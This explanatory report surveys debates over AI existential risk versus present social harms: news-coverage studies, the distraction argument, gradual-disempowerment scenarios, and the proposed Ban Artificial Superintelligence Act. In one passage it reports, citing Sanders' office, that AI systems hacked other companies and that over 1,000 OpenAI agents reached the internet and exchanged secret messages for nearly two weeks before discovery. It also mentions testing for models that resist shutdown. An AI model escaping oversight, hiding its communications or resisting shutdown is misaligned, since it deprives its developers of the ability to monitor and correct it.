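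The figures for discrimination are harder to interpret. The researchers found 37 statements about discrimination and 38 about existential risk, but in GPT-4o's count, nearly twice as many articles mentioned discrimination as existential risk. The model may have applied the label more loosely than the researchers did. Existential risk clearly received less coverage than economic harm or deception, but these data don't establish that it received less than discrimination, one of the harms critics most often say it overshadows.

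The same three researchers used different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a six-country study of 12,385 articles that reported harms. GPT-4o's labels matched the hand-labeled sample much better in this study. But extinction has no separate category. It falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with chatbots that make mistakes and systems nobody can explain. Depending on the country, 14 to 21 percent of articles mentioned something in this category, so the share that mentioned extinction was probably much lower.

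In the United States, 37 percent of the articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31 percent mentioned misuse by malicious people, and 20 percent mentioned misinformation. These categories are also broad. Misuse includes political propaganda, fraud, and weapons that could kill huge numbers of people, so the system safety category leaves out some fears of catastrophe.

Both studies cover only free articles in English, and American outlets published about two-fifths of the articles in the larger one. They count every article equally, whether it was a magazine cover story or a short item few people read. A burst of extinction stories in mid-2023 could have dominated the news for a few weeks and still have made up a small share of nearly three years of coverage. Freethink's account of that period and the low average can therefore both be accurate.

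Fear of extinction can also influence articles that don't name extinction as a harm. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, which often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. An article about AI regulation that makes this comparison in passing might not count as a report of existential risk, but readers may still come to see AI as a threat on that scale.

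Later studies confirm that American coverage is cautious but don't suggest that fear of extinction is the main reason. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American daily newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to infer the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of the North American articles were more often about risk, exploitation, greed and bias. These articles were also more negative in tone, with a predicted 33 percent negative compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects were negative, so coverage of AI there was less negative than other news. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for the generally negative tone of North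 American news, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15 to 5 percentage points.

These large counts end in autumn 2024, so they can't show whether the Hugging Face incident brought more coverage of losing control of AI. They also don't show whether stories about extinction replaced stories about jobs or added to the total. To find out, researchers could count both kinds of article each day in the weeks around May 30, 2023, when the extinction statement appeared. If newspapers had limited room for AI news, articles about jobs and bias should have declined as extinction stories increased, but if the statement made editors more interested in AI generally, both kinds should have increased.

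## Arguments over which risks should come first

The experiments with headlines tested what individuals think, whereas arguments over which risks should come first are mostly about what governments, funders and companies should do.

### Testing the distraction claim

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors, Timnit Gebru and others claimed that talk of existential risk from AI distracts from the harms AI causes today. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated this claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.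 For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both this growth and the alarm about AI. That is the simpler explanation, although dramatic warnings may also have attracted some investors.

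AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but executives were just as prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. The claim that AI executives want to regulate themselves is only partly true today. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI wanted more government oversight than President Donald Trump did, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Yet OpenAI's president was a major donor to a super PAC that wants light regulation, so executives' public warnings don't reliably predict which laws their companies will support.

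There is little evidence about how companies frame the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Google was responding to a present harm that embarrassed it, but one scandal isn't enough to establish which risks companies usually emphasize. A better test would be to count how often their speeches and lobbying address each risk.

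President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But in 2025 he also vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", so his record doesn't show a clear preference for dealing with present harms.

The second premise is that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that searches for AI ethics and funding for organizations that work on it grew or held steady as warnings of extinction spread. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible. Risto Uuk, one of the philosophers, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so he is not a neutral judge. A larger problem with the evidence is that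 present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings. No one has established whether the warnings distracted institutions.

At least one prominent critic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think concern about extinction distracts from AI's other risks, both in individual opinions and in policy. He thought that campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

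### Observed harms and predicted ones

Another argument for putting social concerns first is that they rest on evidence, while the fear of extinction does not. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls job displacement, bias and concentrated power "observable" risks, and calls dangerous superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every kind of mental work) "speculative". He argues that after 60 years of predictions, no AI had sustained its own improvement without human direction, and that progress was getting more expensive. Yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on a well-known exam for language models shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But a model that already gets most questions right can't gain many points, so the exam probably understates later progress.

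Part of El Louadi's argument, written in November 2025, is now out of date. A year later METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). AI is speeding up its own development, though it isn't redesigning itself alone.

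AI systems have also escaped their developers' control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked into other companies. It adds that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. Sanders was promoting a ban and had reason to choose alarming examples. None of these incidents came close to killing everyone, but it is no longer accurate to say that no loss of control has been observed.

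The evidence for social concerns is also less solid than El Louadi suggests. For job displacement, he cites 300 million jobs "at risk", but that figure measures exposure to AI. American payroll records mainly show weaker hiring of young people in some occupations.

Nobody can observe human extinction and then respond to it, so evidence about the risk has to come from smaller failures and from theory, as does evidence about the effects of a full-scale nuclear war. A policy of acting only on harms that have already happened works well for a biased hiring program, which a company can correct, but it would never justify preventing a disaster that can happen only once.

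### Small probabilities and enormous losses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that preventing extinction deserves priority even if extinction is unlikely, because so much would be lost. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, summarize the reasoning, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. For example, with about eight billion people alive, a program that reduced the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives on average. By this measure, it is better than a second program certain to save 10,000 people, even though the first program will almost certainly save no one. Bostrom also counts the generations that would never be born, which makes the loss vastly larger.

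Noema's essay on existential risk compares the argument for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation would justify giving up everything else to avoid it. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, although an asteroid could also wipe out humanity.

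That is a good reply to anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss, but eight billion lives is a finite number. The comparison is also much weaker for people who accept a probability near the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, since people routinely insure against less likely losses.

The Noema essay also asks why AI researchers who believe in the danger don't want to stop all AI research, and suggests that most of them must think extinction is a remote possibility. Employees of leading AI companies later called for something close to such a halt when they endorsed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. But a handful of endorsements doesn't show what most researchers want.

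A better objection to the stakes argument is that nobody can measure whether a safety rule reduces the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, whereas economists can measure whether wage insurance helps displaced workers. A rule might even increase that chance, for example if a pause in one country let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. The size of the stakes is therefore a better reason to study what would reduce the risk than to adopt any particular rule.

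Some critics would rather wait for clearer signs of danger. The Noema essay argues that AI will need people until machines run everything from mines to chip factories, so governments will have many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system could manipulate markets and people to get around these later interventions, so the most important decision is whether to build it. This assumes that the system would be as capable as the definition of superintelligence implies.

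### Rules that serve both purposes

People who expect the same rules to help with both kinds of risk can set much of this dispute aside. Brauner and Chan took this view in 2023, and so does the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she argues that separate systems for social and existential risks leave gaps in which dangers can grow unnoticed. She proposes that regulators in different industries monitor AI's effects and share what they find, while a central body oversees the most advanced AI systems. Research can also help with both kinds of risk. For example, methods for explaining why a model rejected a loan application led to work on detecting dangerous behavior in more powerful models.

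The Noema essay replies that rules for one risk can hinder work on another. Banning companies from publishing their models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also make AI less transparent and protect large companies from competition. The table shows how the effects of four policies might differ.

| Policy | Likely effect on social concerns | Likely effect on existential risk |
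|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before release | can find bias and weak protection against fraud | can find dangerous abilities |
| Limits on publishing models | may strengthen the largest companies | may slow the spread of dangerous systems |
| Wage insurance | helps displaced workers | almost none |
| A pause in advanced AI | delays job losses, but also medical advances | gives safety researchers more time |

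Efforts to address AI's social harms and its extinction risk overlap most in testing and inspection and least in policies that support workers' incomes, so a government with a limited budget would still have to choose. Even a shared testing agency would have to divide its staff between looking for discrimination and looking for signs that a model resists being shut down.

### Disasters that build up

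Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that social harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. In a *decisive* catastrophe, a single very capable system causes a sudden disaster. In an *accumulative* one, smaller harms weaken society for years, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and fake videos have made reasoned public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

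Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is much more connected, noting that COVID-19 spread quickly from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered. She also responds to the objection that nobody could predict so many interacting causes, arguing that governments should monitor for warning signs. Governments don't yet know which signs to look for or how much damage would be too much.

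Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the more modest claim that existing AI could worsen other threats. For instance, an AI arms race could make nuclear powers less willing to cooperate. Their claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require AI to destroy civilization by itself, but it leaves open how much AI adds to the danger.

If Kasirzadeh is right, protecting jobs and public debate also helps prevent extinction. But the argument covers only harms that weaken whole societies. If an algorithm wrongly denies a few hundred people a mortgage, they deserve help even though the error is unlikely to contribute to the end of civilization.

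### From lost jobs to lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without human work. If machines did that work, people would lose much of their influence, and institutions could gradually become less responsive to what people want. The evidence is better for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones.

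Companies that insist on human workers and human decisions will lose business to competitors that don't. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could push companies to automate more than is good even for them. If ten equal companies share a market, one that replaces its workers keeps all the savings but bears only about a tenth of the resulting fall in customers' spending. Each company therefore automates, and all of them end up with poorer customers. The model shows that this trap is possible, but whether it matters in practice depends on how much new demand and new work automation creates.

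As people earn less from work, they lose economic influence. They can't put pressure on an employer by striking if it doesn't need them, and their boycotts have little force if they have little to spend. So far this has not happened on a large scale. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and that consumer spending is around 70 percent. Economists' models predict that labor's share would collapse if machines could do everything, so such a loss of influence is plausible but depends on how far automation goes.

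Governments that depend on workers' taxes have a reason to educate workers, keep them healthy and listen to them. That reason would weaken if the taxes came from AI companies instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded this way to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

This comparison is the best historical evidence for the argument, but some accounts exaggerate it. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent a lot of oil money on public services and government jobs. The main thing their citizens lack is political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive large resource revenues.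 But Norway still taxes its workers heavily, so it is an imperfect test of what would happen if a government no longer needed them.

Governments also need people to enforce their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats the population has to worry about what the army will do. Automated weapons and surveillance could remove that check. Governments already use AI for surveillance, but none has an army that can operate without soldiers.

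*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers fears of disempowerment by saying that people would still have the vote, so they could go on electing representatives and regulating AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that elections could continue but matter less and less, as politicians rely on AI for advice and even for drafting laws too complicated for humans to understand. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence elections, as their super PACs already try to do.

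A universal income would replace lost wages, but it would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes. That government would have more power over its citizens because it could cut off an opponent's income. Countries could reduce this danger by giving people shares in AI companies or writing the payments into their constitutions, but both protections rely on courts and elections that still work.

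The last step, from lost influence to extinction, has the least support. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities. This would happen only if governments allowed it and voters couldn't stop them. They concede that people might remain rich while losing influence, but they count a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe even if nobody starves.

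In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another but neglect human reactions that would slow the process, such as protest and political conflict. The 2026 US midterms give his objection some support. Voters rejected nearly all the AI data centers on the ballot, long before machines had replaced most workers.

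Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance but expect competition to defeat it, because a country that limits AI could fall behind its rivals. Rivals sometimes agree to limits, as nuclear arms treaties show, but agreement can come only after a long arms race. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict.

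### Concentrated power

People who fear extinction and people who fear inequality often both worry about power being concentrated in a few hands. El Louadi quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as saying in 2025 that talk of science fiction diverts attention from "three or four companies that answer to no one". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give an example of what such companies can do. When the Australian government proposed in 2021 to make Google and Facebook pay for news, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country and Facebook restricted news outlets on its site before the companies reached a compromise with the government.

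Large companies were powerful before chatbots, but AI could add to their power by making them less dependent on workers. It could do the same for a president or a general. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the owners might gradually hand decisions to AI systems they can't understand. These dangers call for different protections. Breaking up a monopoly might limit the power of its owners, but ten smaller companies competing to automate could hand over decisions just as quickly.

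Measures against extinction can also concentrate power. Kasirzadeh thinks the danger from a superintelligent system calls for central control, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. An agency strong enough to stop anyone from building such a system could also decide who may use advanced AI, and a government could abuse that authority. Courts and elected legislatures can reduce the risk of abuse, but people who most fear extinction may still disagree with those who most fear concentrated power about how strong the agency should be.

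### Political alliances

Politicians increasingly raise both kinds of concern together. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Unlike the extinction statement of 2023, it listed economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties among the dangers. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

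Sanders came to the subject through jobs. That same month he published a Senate staff report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff got this number by having ChatGPT assess how much of each occupation's work machines could do, so it is only a rough estimate of how many jobs are exposed to automation. The report's remedies included a 32-hour work week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

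By March 2026, Sanders was warning about job losses and extinction together. Announcing the bill to halt data center construction, he said that AI would affect the economy, democracy and "even our very survival", PC Gamer reported. Under the bill, construction could resume only after Congress had required government approval of AI systems before release and adopted policies to prevent job displacement, according to Gizmodo. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited the 2023 pause letter in support of the bill. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to create a public investment fund.

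In September, after a series of AI-powered cyberattacks, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that Casar had earlier urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with working people against billionaires.

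The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

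Although Sanders and Casar were known for warning that AI would cause job loss, their one-page summary of the bill doesn't mention jobs. Leaving jobs out may have made it easier to find allies. A week before introducing the bill, Sanders attended a conference on AI with Republicans, including Bannon. People who agree on stopping superintelligence may still disagree about taxing AI companies or sharing their profits, and a law that only forbids a technology lets them postpone that argument.

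### The case against the ban

Critics object most to how much the bill would forbid. Del Schlangen points out in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that it would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw existing products. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists another trait, the capacity to deceive humans, which could also cover many current models.

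The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is just as broad, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks. A system no smarter than a person could therefore be permanently banned. Schlangen adds that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and that its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. These objections are convincing, because people who face prison need to know what the law forbids. Congress could meet some of them by rewriting the definitions.

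Others oppose stopping in one country alone. Trump describes AI as a race with China whose winner will dominate, and some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department seek such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them. Supporters can answer that the United States is ahead and has some time to spare, but how much time is uncertain.

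Even some people who share the sponsors' fears want something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an agreement that each side could verify and enforce. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that no other industry gets to set its own limits on risk.

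The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes. Such a law would give workers who lose their jobs no money and no say in how employers use AI. But it might slow the progress that the gloomiest job forecasts assume, giving Congress more time to decide how to help displaced workers.
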